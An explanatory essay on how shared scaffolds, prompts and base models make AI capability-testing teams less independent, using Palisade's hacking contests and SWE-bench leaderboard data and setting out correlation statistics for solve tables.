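# How many independent teams? Correcting for shared scaffolds, prompts and base models in AI capability testing

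## Why several teams test one model, and why counting them can mislead

AI capability testing tries to find out what a trained model can do, usually by setting it tasks and counting how many it solves. The count also depends on how well testers word the instructions and whether they give the model a command line. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for getting the best performance a model can give on a task. One team may do this poorly, so evaluators sometimes let several teams try and compare the scores. Close agreement is weaker evidence the more the teams shared, so simply counting teams can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

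Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried the approach in public in March 2025. It held a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans with Hack The Box, a company that provides online hacking practice. The contest used the Capture The Flag format, in which each challenge hides a short string of text, the flag, and a team scores by breaking whatever protects it. There were 20 challenges, all in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that they set the difficulty so that an older Palisade agent would solve about half the challenges. Nearly all of the 403 teams that signed up were human.

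Nobody picked the AI entrants for variety. Palisade invited nine start-ups in offensive AI security, but none took part. One research group and one frontier lab accepted invitations, and the other outside entrants volunteered. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, two of them Palisade's own. An agent here means a base model (the trained model a team starts from) plus a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions).

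| Agent | Solved, of 20 | What the entrants or organisers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | Own scaffold, about 500 hours of development |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | Off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges |
| FCT | 19 | Nothing under this name |
| Imperturbable | 19 | Claude Code and a modified EnIGMA, a research agent for hacking tasks; 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18 | Nothing |
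| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Nothing |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | Palisade's earlier agent design |

Other counts differ slightly. *AI vs Human* (2025), by the co-organiser Hack The Box, lists eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude solved 19, finished 30th overall and came fourth among eight AI teams. Petrov and Volkov give 30th place to FCT, the one entrant from a frontier lab, so FCT is almost certainly Claude. But they list FCT third among the AI teams, not fourth, so an agent missing from their list finished ahead of it, also with 19. Which model that agent ran on is unknown. No account disputes that every AI team missed the same challenge.

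### Five confirmations or one?

Two of the four listed agents at 19 used Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, wholly or in part. Anthropic's own entry may have done so too. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), researcher Keane Lucas entered Claude in several contests using only the chat site Claude.ai and Claude Code, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's best model. Anthropic says that in this contest Claude had tools to read the challenge files and submit flags without a human in between, which is more than a chat window offers.

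CAI, from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, had its own scaffold. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) does not name the model used in the contest run. However, the team had compared seven models on 23 earlier challenges and used the best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for their other runs on Hack The Box. It is quite possible that all four listed agents ran on one base model and three of them on one scaffold, but this is undocumented.

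The entrants also put in very different amounts of work. CAI took about 500 hours, Imperturbable took 17, and Palisade wrote a prompt for a finished product. All three got the same score, so it probably reflects something they shared, either the model or the limits of the test. Palisade also got both a 19 and a 14 by entering two different agents, so counting teams seems a poor way to count separate attempts.

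### What a team adds to a model

Teams can add many things to a model when they test it. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and having copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, warns that estimates can be wrong in either direction. Weak elicitation leaves abilities hidden under default settings, while elicitation that overfits to the test also gives a false estimate.

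Teams can easily copy some of these additions from one another, such as prompt recipes, which are reusable patterns of instructions, examples and sampling rules. Imperturbable's author kept adjusting his prompts to stop the model from guessing flags by their likely meaning, to make it inspect a task before choosing a strategy, and to steer it towards tools it could handle. Another team could copy those prompts in an afternoon. Teams can copy scaffolds too, and having many different scaffolds may matter less than their number suggests. *Harness Engineering*, a 2026 study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes as a hypothesis that success rises steeply with the first few components and then flattens. A deliberately minimal agent reportedly solved about 74 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. If the hypothesis holds, teams with quite different scaffolds could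 reach similar success rates, at a level set by the base model.

Evaluators still have good reason to want more than one team. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which elicitation made a bigger difference than the model version on certain agentic tasks. UK AISI describes elicitation as partly craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. Any single team brings habits and blind spots to it. Petrov and Volkov point to earlier evaluations that badly underestimated the models they tested, and want open contests to reduce the field's dependence on one team's assumptions.

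### The inference from agreement

From there it is a short step to a stronger conclusion: several teams tried, their scores agree, so little ability is left to find. CAI's developers took that step. Looking back on the contest in December 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, wrote that the concentrated AI scores "suggest current autonomous agents have reached a performance ceiling" on standard challenges of this kind. (Two of the listed agents had stopped at 14, so the scores were less concentrated than that sounds.)

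One genuine solve is enough to show that an AI agent can do a task, so the 19 solved challenges don't need agreement between teams. A second team's solve mostly adds reassurance that the first wasn't a fluke. The claim about a ceiling rests on the twentieth challenge, which every team failed. A team's failure is evidence against an ability only if that team might have succeeded where the others failed. If five teams ran the same agent with the same blind spot, the other four were certain to fail once the first had.

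Palisade's next contest is a fairly clean example of how this goes wrong. Later in March 2025 it hosted an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box event with 62 challenges. Palisade entered three agents: one built on Claude Code, one on Aider (an open-source coding assistant) and its React&Plan design. They solved 5, 3 and 2 challenges. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. If nobody else had entered, three seemingly separate results would have suggested that AI could solve fewer than one in ten of these challenges. CAI, another entrant, solved 20 before its developers switched it off after three hours.

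The AI teams in AI vs. Humans may all have missed the same challenge simply because it was hard. Anthropic notes that only about 14 percent of the participating human teams solved it, the lowest rate of any challenge. Eight teams drawn at random from that field would all miss it about three times in ten, even without a shared method. But the leading AI teams were stronger than the average entrant, so a better comparison is with the top human teams. Hack The Box counted 19 human teams with a perfect score, and Petrov and Volkov's rankings leave room for only nine or ten that solved exactly 19 challenges. About two in three of the human teams that solved at least 19 challenges therefore solved them all. Five independent AI teams with those odds would all fall short about once in 240 contests. This comparison is rough, since it selects human teams by their final score, and many of those teams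 had several members. Still, it suggests that the AI teams shared a weakness that strong human teams did not have.

Nobody established what the weakness was. Hack The Box guessed that the agents may have been unable to run a program and inspect its memory. That explanation fits CAI poorly, because its framework lets the model execute Linux commands.

The scoring also makes teams' results more alike. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a 2026 post for the security firm OtterSec, Debono observes that when each challenge is either solved or unsolved, all teams share the same maximum score, and near it the remaining differences between them come down to luck or spending. With 20 challenges and several agents able to solve 19, those agents' scores could hardly differ.

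The number of teams has grown much larger since. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 had 120 active AI-agent teams on 36 challenges, according to OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best AI team solved 32, while one human team solved all 36. If most of the AI teams ran the same few agents, 120 overstates how many independent attempts support the finding that no AI team solved every challenge. Good practice may make this problem worse. UK AISI wants evaluators to adopt common tools and shared norms for elicitation, which should improve each test but also make any two testers more likely to miss the same thing.

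### Two teams in four cells

An evaluator cannot tell from total scores how far two teams overlap. Two teams that each solve 10 of 20 tasks may have solved the same ten or had none in common. To check, the evaluator needs a solve table, which has one row per task and one column per team, with a 1 where the team solved the task and a 0 where it did not. For any two teams, each task falls into one of four cells, depending on which of them solved it. The example below uses two invented teams, A and B, which each solve 60 of 100 tasks. The number in brackets is the count expected if B's results were unrelated to A's.

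| | B solved it | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | 52 (36) | 8 (24) |
| **A did not** | 8 (24) | 32 (16) |

The bottom row shows the 40 tasks that Team A failed. If Team B's results were statistically independent of A's, B would have solved 60 percent of those tasks, its overall success rate, or 24. It solved 8. Yes/no outcomes are correlated when knowing how A did on a task changes the odds for B. When the correlation is positive, there are more tasks that both teams solve or both fail, and fewer that only one solves, than there would be if the results were independent. A correlation coefficient can summarize the four cells in a single figure, but it can't by itself explain the correlation, since two teams with nothing in common will still both solve the easy tasks and both fail the hard ones.

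A alone solved 60 tasks, and A and B together solved 68. Two unrelated teams of the same strength would have solved 84. B therefore added 8 solves where an independent team would have added 24, so for finding missed abilities, the pair is much closer to one team than to two.

The effective number of teams is the number of independent teams that would give the same evidence, for a stated purpose, as the correlated teams an evaluator actually has. If ten teams solve and fail exactly the same tasks, the other nine sets of results repeat the first, and the ten teams count as one. Even ten runs of one agent rarely match this closely, because a model's output is partly random and a repeat run may solve a task that earlier runs failed. If the teams' successes and failures are unrelated, the ten count as ten. Real groups usually fall somewhere in between, so ten teams may provide only as much evidence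 as three independent ones.

The purpose of the testing matters because the same overlap between teams affects different questions differently. An evaluator who wants the teams' average score can use the design effect, a long-standing correction from survey statistics that measures how much correlation increases the uncertainty of a mean. An evaluator who wants to know whether any team could have solved the twentieth challenge has to consider the case where every team failed, and may get a different effective number of teams from the same ten.

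## Deciding which shared components matter, and recording them

The purpose of the testing also determines which kinds of sharing make teams redundant. If an evaluator wants to know what one named model can do, every team has to use that model, so only shared scaffolds, prompts, tools and techniques make their work redundant. If the evaluator wants to know what current AI can do, sharing a model also makes teams redundant, because a weakness in that model holds back every team that chose it.

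### Five agents, two questions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software bugs, and its public leaderboard takes entries from companies, universities and individuals. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 19 of the agents on the leaderboard. Five of them are enough to show how much it matters which shared components are counted.

| Scaffold | Base model | Bugs solved |
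|---|---|---|
| EPAM AI/Run | Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| OpenHands | Kimi K2 | 65.4% |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what Claude 4 Sonnet can do. The last two rows concern other models, so the evaluator sets them aside. The remaining three agents use three different scaffolds, so they could represent up to three separate attempts to get the model's best performance.

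Now suppose the question is what AI in general could do at the time. All five agents are relevant, but the three Claude agents have a model in common and the three OpenHands agents have a scaffold in common. The evaluator can pick at most two agents that share neither, such as SWE-agent with Claude and OpenHands with GPT-5. So the broader question brings in two more agents and still ends up with fewer separate attempts. (This count treats a shared model and a shared scaffold as equally serious. They probably aren't, since Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same model agreed on more tasks than agents with the same scaffold.)

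Anyone asking what a particular model can do also has to decide how to treat entries that combine it with other models, as many entries do. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) describes an entry called AgentScope that made several attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let a version of the open model Qwen2.5 choose among them. Claude wrote the patches, so it seems fair to count a solved bug as something Claude can do. Another entry, Devlo, had three models from three companies write candidate patches. Unless Devlo discloses which model's patch it submitted for each bug, its solved bugs are evidence of what AI can do in general, but not of what any one of the three models can do.

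### What passes between teams

Open-source scaffolds are the easiest component to share because they come as working software. Researchers at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon created SWE-agent and later released a simpler version, mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands is a larger platform for building software agents. Evaluators also have standard options. The UK institute's testing toolkit, Inspect, includes ready-made agents, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has one called Terminus.

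A team that adopts a scaffold also adopts its weaknesses. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 coding agents and found that mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten its record of a long session and crashes when the record exceeds what the model can take in at once. Teams that run it unmodified on the same model will therefore tend to fail the same long tasks. Teams that share a scaffold also tend to share successes. Aider, the coding assistant behind one of Palisade's agents, checks each edit for errors, runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model for another try. Every team that uses Aider this way gets the same class of mistakes repaired.

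Sharing can also be partial. DARS is a copy of SWE-agent's code, modified to add a search procedure. Later fixes to SWE-agent don't reach DARS, so the two can diverge. mini-SWE-agent has its own control loop but uses the same software in which SWE-agent's commands run, so a fault in that software could affect both.

Teams often adopt a scaffold's prompt along with the scaffold. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), a study of training methods for coding agents, reprints the OpenHands system prompt that its agents used. Such prompts can shape how a model works. SWE-agent's prompt includes instructions to explore the code, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit, run the script again and then think about edge cases. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same models under both scaffolds and found more reproduction scripts with SWE-agent and more searching with OpenHands, though the total amount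 of checking was nearly the same. Two teams with the same prompt are likely to look in the same places first, and both could waste the same effort on a bug that is hard to reproduce.

Systems can also be related through their training data, which is harder to notice. Martinez and Franch report that SWE-agent-LM-32B is a Qwen2.5 model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold. Its name doesn't mention Claude, and an evaluator who lists only base models would count it as unrelated to Claude.

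Techniques can spread as ideas between teams that share no code. One example is best-of-many sampling, in which a team generates many answers and picks one, sometimes by majority voting, which selects the most common answer. The original version of Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps for repairing code, generated about 40 candidate patches per bug and took a vote, according to Rombaut. Voting also appears in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of contests on the data-science platform Kaggle. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) says the first winner used a vote over 48 candidates, and *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) reports results from votes over 64.

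Voting makes teams' failures more alike. Suppose two teams use the same model, which gets a certain yes/no problem right 40 percent of the time. If each team makes one attempt and the first fails, the second still has a 40 percent chance. If each team takes a majority vote over 25 attempts, the second team's chance falls to about 15 percent, because the vote usually returns the model's more common answer, which is wrong here. Sampling with a reliable test for correct answers has a different effect, since one success is enough. A team that makes 40 attempts at a task the model solves 5 percent of the time will succeed about 87 percent of the time. Another team that does the same will usually succeed too, and both will fail on tasks the model has practically no chance of solving.

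Test-time training changes the model's weights during the test, using examples that resemble the task. Two teams that generate those examples by the same method give the model the same extra training, with the same gaps.

The organiser's limits on time and computing power affect every team. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* describes the second Olympiad's strict time limits and its rule that systems answer problems one at a time, which made it harder to divide the time between problems. A problem that takes longer than the limit allows will look unsolvable however many teams try it, so comparing teams can't reveal that the limit was the cause. The evaluator needs to log which attempts ran out of time and repeat some of them with a larger allowance.

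Contestants also learn from each other's public Kaggle notebooks, which contain code that others can copy and run. *Model Capability Dominates* cites one whose title begins "44-50", presumably a score of 44 out of 50. A team that starts from that notebook inherits roughly the same 44 successes and, until it changes something, mostly the same six failures. Forum posts spread smaller pieces, such as a prompt or a setting, which are harder to trace.

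### How common the sharing is

The available measures of use are indirect. Rombaut reports GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects, as of early 2026. OpenHands had 70,000, SWE-agent 19,000 and mini-SWE-agent 4,000. Three command-line agents had more: OpenCode with 135,000, Google's Gemini CLI with 100,000 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with 72,000.

Stars are a poor guide to what teams use in tests. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard in September 2025, and 21 of them used mini-SWE-agent, which has a modest following. Princeton submitted all 21, each with a different model. Together they show how 21 models perform with one scaffold, which is evidence of what current AI can do, but they include only one attempt with any particular model. Of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, 12 ran on either SWE-agent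 or OpenHands, though the study covers only a selection of the leaderboard's entries.

Popularity also shifts quickly. By September 2026, *Harness Engineering* treated two other systems, Hermes and Pi, as the newest to reach mass adoption. Lists of open-source projects leave out Claude Code, even though contest entrants plainly use it. Rombaut excluded it because Anthropic had not published its source.

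Many entries with different names build on the same earlier agents. In their 2025 study, Martinez and Franch trace several to Agentless. Agentless Lite simplifies it, another entry adds RepoGraph, a code-mapping tool, and OrcaLoca replaces the step that finds the faulty code but keeps the repair and selection steps. Others, including DARS and an entry from the company Nebius, build on SWE-agent. Augment, a maker of coding tools, built its agent on a minimal scaffold from Anthropic.

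### What the SWE-bench record leaves out

The leaderboard does not require entrants to explain how they got their results, so Martinez and Franch searched papers, blog posts, code repositories and LinkedIn. They still could not classify the design of 16 of the 99 Verified entries then available. Their later study found no model named for 18 of the 133 entries available by September 2025. The source code of 51 entries was closed, so outsiders could not check what their developers had copied.

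Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tried to work from the leaderboard's own data files as of 30 July 2026. Only 61 of 134 Verified submissions (46 percent) had a single usable model tag. The same model sometimes appeared under different names, such as "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet", and some tags contained a web address instead of a name. Liu and colleagues had to standardise the tags by hand and infer each scaffold from the submission's title.

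By contrast, Martinez and Franch had found 94 entries that reported using a single model. The two studies differ in date and method, but the gap suggests that for about thirty entries the model was public and only missing from the machine-readable data, an omission that would be easy to fix.

The 61 submissions covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations. To tell whether a shared scaffold or a shared model does more to make results similar, an evaluator needs agents that share one and differ in the other. Such comparisons are scarce with so few combinations. Liu and colleagues could estimate scaffold and model effects together on only 20 combinations, involving 10 scaffolds and 7 models.

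A record that names both the scaffold and the model can still mislead. Three submissions paired EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 bugs. The scaffold seems to have changed a great deal between submissions while keeping its name.

### A form for teams to fill in

Liu and colleagues recommend that leaderboards record the model, the scaffold and its version in a structured field, along with the number of attempts. An evaluator who hires or invites teams can ask for more detail. The form below covers the ways teams share work.

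| Field | What the team enters |
|---|---|
| People | Members, employers and any other entries they worked on |
| Base models | Exact name and date of each model, and its job: writing answers, reviewing them or choosing among them |
| Extra training | The data, and which model and scaffold produced it |
| Scaffold | Name and exact version, the project it came from, and whether the team copied that project's code or imports it |
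| Changes to the scaffold | For each of six parts: inherited, altered or new |
| Prompts | Full text, with the source of any borrowed passage |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how the team picks the final answer |
| Limits | Time, steps, text volume and hardware allowed per task |
| Outside material | Notebooks, forum posts and write-ups consulted, with dates |
| Discarded set-ups | Other configurations the team tested and dropped |

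The six parts come from a survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026). They are what the model observes, how the scaffold assembles the model's context, the control loop, the actions available to the model, the store of files and progress, and the checks on the model's work. An evaluator learns far more from a line on each part than from the phrase "modified OpenHands". If a team rewrote only the checks, its agent will probably still fail where the original control loop fails.

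The field for people matters because one organisation may enter twice, as Palisade did in AI vs. Humans. The last field guards against selective reporting. Martinez and Franch warn that a leaderboard entrant may try several models and submit only the best result. If five teams each try the same three set-ups and keep the same winner, their results won't show that they all chose from the same three.

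Companies may not want to reveal all this. Martinez and Franch see a trade-off between transparency and participation, and suggest that the leaderboard's light requirements may be one reason industry supplied 74 of the 133 entries. An evaluator running a private exercise can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the forms confidential and publishing only which teams belong together. The operators of a public leaderboard have less leverage and may have to accept only the model, scaffold and version.

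### Grouping the teams before scoring

The evaluator uses the forms to sort teams into lineage groups, which are sets of teams whose systems descend from the same scaffold, recipe or technique. There is a known reason to expect correlated results from teams in the same group, but the evaluator has to estimate the strength of that correlation from the results.

A workable rule puts two teams in one group if any of these conditions holds:

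- **Forks.** One scaffold is a copy of the other, or both are copies of a third, with or without changes.
- **Dependencies.** Both systems run the same imported code for their control loop or their tools.
- **Prompts and recipes.** At least half of the shorter prompt also appears in the longer one, in matching runs of eight words or more, or both teams started from the same notebook or published implementation.
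- **Models, for the broad question only.** Both use the same base model, or one model learned from the other's output.

Links carry over, so if A belongs with B and B with C, all three form one group. The figures of one half and eight words are arbitrary. They are meant to stop the evaluator from deciding case by case and to keep stock phrases from linking unrelated teams. For instance, the standard prompts of SWE-agent and OpenHands open with almost the same sentence about a helpful assistant that can use a computer. Mehtiyev and Assunção put the full instructions at about 350 and 5,602 characters, so that sentence makes up roughly a fifth of the shorter set, which is not enough to link the two.

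Sharing a very common technique shouldn't be enough to link two teams. Seven of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study mainly use the same simple loop, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Treating the loop as evidence of a common origin would put about half the field in one group and make the grouping useless. The drawback is that the groups won't reflect any weakness that agents share because of the loop.

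The problem with carrying links over is that one minor component can join two large families. An example is the scaffolds of eight SWE-bench entries: Agentless-1.5, its OrcaLoca and RepoGraph variants, SWE-agent, DARS, Nebius, Anthropic's minimal scaffold and Augment. The rule sorts them into three groups, descended from Agentless, SWE-agent and Anthropic's scaffold. But DARS also uses RepoGraph, so if any shared component counts, the Agentless and SWE-agent families merge, leaving two groups.

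It is hard to say in advance which version is right, so the evaluator should draw up both and run the analysis with each. The broad version matters because a rule based only on control loops and prompts might have put Palisade's three agents at Cyber Apocalypse in three groups, even though the harness fault that Petrov and Volkov describe held back all three.

If some teams decline to fill in the form, the evaluator can run the analysis twice, once with each of them as a separate group and once with all of them in the largest group. If the conclusion holds only in the first analysis, it depends on the unchecked assumption that these teams are separate.

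All of this has to happen before anyone involved sees the scores. Almost any two agents have something in common, so an evaluator who knows the results can easily find a reason to join two teams that agree or separate two that differ. The groups would then match the results by construction, and a high correlation inside them would mean nothing. A simple safeguard is to collect the forms when teams submit their systems, have two people without access to the results apply the rule separately, and store a dated copy of the groups before scoring begins.

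## Estimating the correlation from the table of solved tasks

Once the groups are recorded, the evaluator scores the runs, fills in the solve table, and uses it to calculate how similar the teams' columns are. Each method below estimates the raw correlation, which still includes any similarity that arises because some tasks are hard for everyone.

### Two teams: the phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to columns of 0s and 1s. Let *a* be the number of tasks that both teams solved, *b* the number that only Team A solved, *c* the number that only Team B solved, and *d* the number that neither solved. Then

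φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Phi is 1 when the two columns match exactly and 0 when knowing one team's result on a task doesn't help predict the other's. It is negative when each team tends to solve what the other fails. The two invented teams from the first section, with 52 tasks solved by both and 32 by neither, have a phi of 0.67.

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the public SWE-bench Verified results of three tools that all ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of them, OpenHands, solved 265 of the 500 bugs. Another, Tools Claude, an Anthropic agent with a simpler scaffold, solved 245.

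| | Tools Claude solved it | Tools Claude did not |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenHands solved it** | 205 | 60 |
| **OpenHands did not** | 40 | 195 |

The numerator is 205 × 195 − 60 × 40 = 37,575. The denominator is the square root of 265 × 235 × 245 × 255, or about 62,375, so phi is about 0.60. Tools Claude solved 77 percent of the bugs that OpenHands solved and 17 percent of those that OpenHands failed. The difference, about 60 percentage points, is always close to phi when the teams' totals are similar.

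Researchers who compare AI systems with people often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied it to right and wrong answers under the name "error consistency". OpenHands and Tools Claude had the same outcome on 80 percent of the bugs, where chance would give about 50 percent, so their kappa is also 0.60. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that if one system copies another's outcome with some fixed probability, and otherwise succeeds or fails independently at the same overall rate, kappa equals the probability of copying. The two tools therefore agree about as much as they would if one had copied the other's outcome on 60 percent of the bugs, though neither needs to have copied anything.

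### More than two teams: the variance ratio

Eight teams make 28 pairs, and few readers will learn much from 28 phi coefficients. The evaluator can calculate their average from the number of teams that solved each task. The invented example below has eight teams and 50 tasks.

| Teams that solved the task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of tasks** | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

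The teams have 208 solves out of a possible 400, so the average success rate *p* is 0.52. A single team's result on a task has variance p(1 − p). If the *k* teams were independent, these variances would add, so the number of teams solving a task would have variance kp(1 − p), or 8 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 2.00.

Correlation increases the variance, because teams that succeed together push the count up together and teams that fail together pull it down. Each team has k − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the average correlation between two teams. The full variance is therefore kp(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ], and dividing by the variance for independent teams leaves

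variance ratio = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

In the example, tasks have an average of 4.16 solves, and the variance of the count is 10.13. The variance ratio is 10.13 / 2.00, or about 5.07, so ρ = (5.07 − 1) / 7, or about 0.58.

Counting pairs of teams gives the same answer. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for repeated answers from one model, and the same arithmetic works for teams. With 28 pairs and 50 tasks, there are 1,400 cases to check, and both teams solved the task in 582 of them, or 41.6 percent. If the teams were independent, the expected share would be 0.52 × 0.52, or 27.0 percent. The excess of 14.5 points, divided by p(1 − p), is again 0.58.

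The published totals for the three SWE-bench tools are enough to try this on real results. The third tool, the fixed-sequence Agentless, solved 254 bugs, including 30 that neither of the others solved, and at least one tool failed on 329 of the 500. It follows that all three tools solved 171 bugs, exactly two solved 87, exactly one solved 77 and none solved the other 165. The variance ratio is 2.1 and the average correlation is 0.56. Since OpenHands and Tools Claude correlate at 0.60, Agentless must correlate with them at about 0.54 on average. Its quite different design seems to have made its results only slightly less similar to theirs, and a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance.

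### What the pile-up at both ends reveals

The correlation is visible in the eight-team table before any calculation, since all eight teams had the same result on 24 of the 50 tasks. The beta-binomial model describes this pattern in full, and the table below compares it with what independent teams would produce.

| Teams that solved the task | Observed tasks | Expected if independent | Expected under the beta-binomial |
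|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.3 | 13.0 |

If the teams were independent, about 35 tasks would have been solved by three, four or five of them. The observed table has nine such tasks, and most of the rest were solved by all or nearly all of the teams, or by few or none.

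In the beta-binomial model, each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Each team then succeeds or fails independently with that probability. Yu and colleagues give p = α / (α + β) and ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1). An evaluator who already has *p* and ρ can solve for α and β. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, define s = (1 − ρ) / ρ, which gives α = ps and β = (1 − p)s. In the example, *s* is 0.72, α is about 0.37 and β is about 0.34. When both parameters are below 1, the beta distribution is U-shaped, so for most tasks, any given team is either very likely or very unlikely to succeed.

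The probability that exactly *j* of *k* teams solve a task is C(k, j) × B(j + α, k − j + β) / B(α, β), where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* teams from *k* and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can calculate. The probability that no team solves a task is easy to calculate by hand. The first team fails with probability 0.48. Its failure is evidence that the task is harder, so the next team fails with probability (β + 1) / (α + β + 1), or 0.78. The probability rises to 0.86 for the third team and 0.95 for the eighth. Multiplying all eight probabilities gives 0.226, or an expected 11.3 tasks out of 50. If the teams were independent, each would fail with probability 0.48, and all eight would fail on about one task in 350.

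*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes the model's use on similar data from biology, the number of affected fetuses in a litter, where siblings tend to share the same fate. Other models can have the same average and correlation. Suppose that all eight teams copied one result on 58 percent of the tasks and were independent on the rest. The average correlation would still be 0.58, but we would expect fewer than one task to have exactly seven solves, and the table has six. These near misses suggest that tasks differ by degrees, which is a good reason to look at the whole distribution before trusting a single coefficient.

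Ignoring the correlation can badly distort the estimates. Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge the same answers ten times each, then fitted a standard statistical model that treats the ten judgments of an answer as independent once its true label is known. Because the counts piled up at zero and ten, the fitted error rates were close to zero, and the total error rate was underestimated in all 42 settings tested. An evaluator who assumes the teams are independent risks a similar mistake, treating twelve tasks that all eight teams failed as twelve very well-established limits.

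### A check by analysis of variance

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two results on the same task. Analysis of variance estimates it by comparing the variation between tasks with the variation within them. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give the usual formula:

ICC = (BMS − WMS) / [BMS + (k − 1)WMS]

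BMS, the between-task mean square, is *k* times the variance of the *n* tasks' success rates, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. WMS, the within-task mean square, is the sum of squared differences between each result and its task's success rate, divided by n(k − 1). For the eight-team table, BMS is 1.293 and WMS is 0.104, so the intraclass correlation is 0.59. The n − 1 makes this slightly higher than the variance-ratio estimate. With 50 tasks, if the two estimates differ by more than a few hundredths, there is probably an arithmetic error or a mishandled missing result.

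For teams that are supposed to check one another's work, a value of 0.75 for this coefficient means a great deal of duplication. Readers who know the coefficient from other fields may take a high value as good news. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure whether one agent behaves consistently from run to run, and follows the convention that 0.75 or more is good reliability.

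### Unequal scores and nearly solved benchmarks

Phi can reach 1 only if the two teams solve the same number of tasks. If the stronger team solves a share p₁ of the tasks and the weaker a share p₂, phi cannot exceed √[p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))]. This cap is 0.92 for OpenHands and Tools Claude, which hardly matters, but it matters a lot for Palisade's two agents in AI vs. Humans, which solved 19 and 14 of the 20 challenges. Their phi equals their cap of 0.35, because the weaker agent also missed the one challenge that the stronger agent missed. Someone who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that the two agents were largely unrelated.

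Some analysts divide phi by its cap. That would give Palisade's pair a perfect 1 based on a single shared failure, so reporting the cap next to phi seems safer.

Unequal scores also lower the variance-ratio estimate, because kp(1 − p) treats all the teams as equally strong. Summing p(1 − p) over the teams, using each team's own p, corrects this. If four of the eight teams had solved 32 tasks and the other four 20, the variance for independent teams would be 1.88, and the estimate would rise from 0.58 to 0.63.

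*Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for medical raters. Its coefficient for "agreement" counts differences in the raters' general level as disagreement, while the one for "consistency" ignores them. Consistency is the better measure of duplication, since being weaker overall doesn't make a team more independent.

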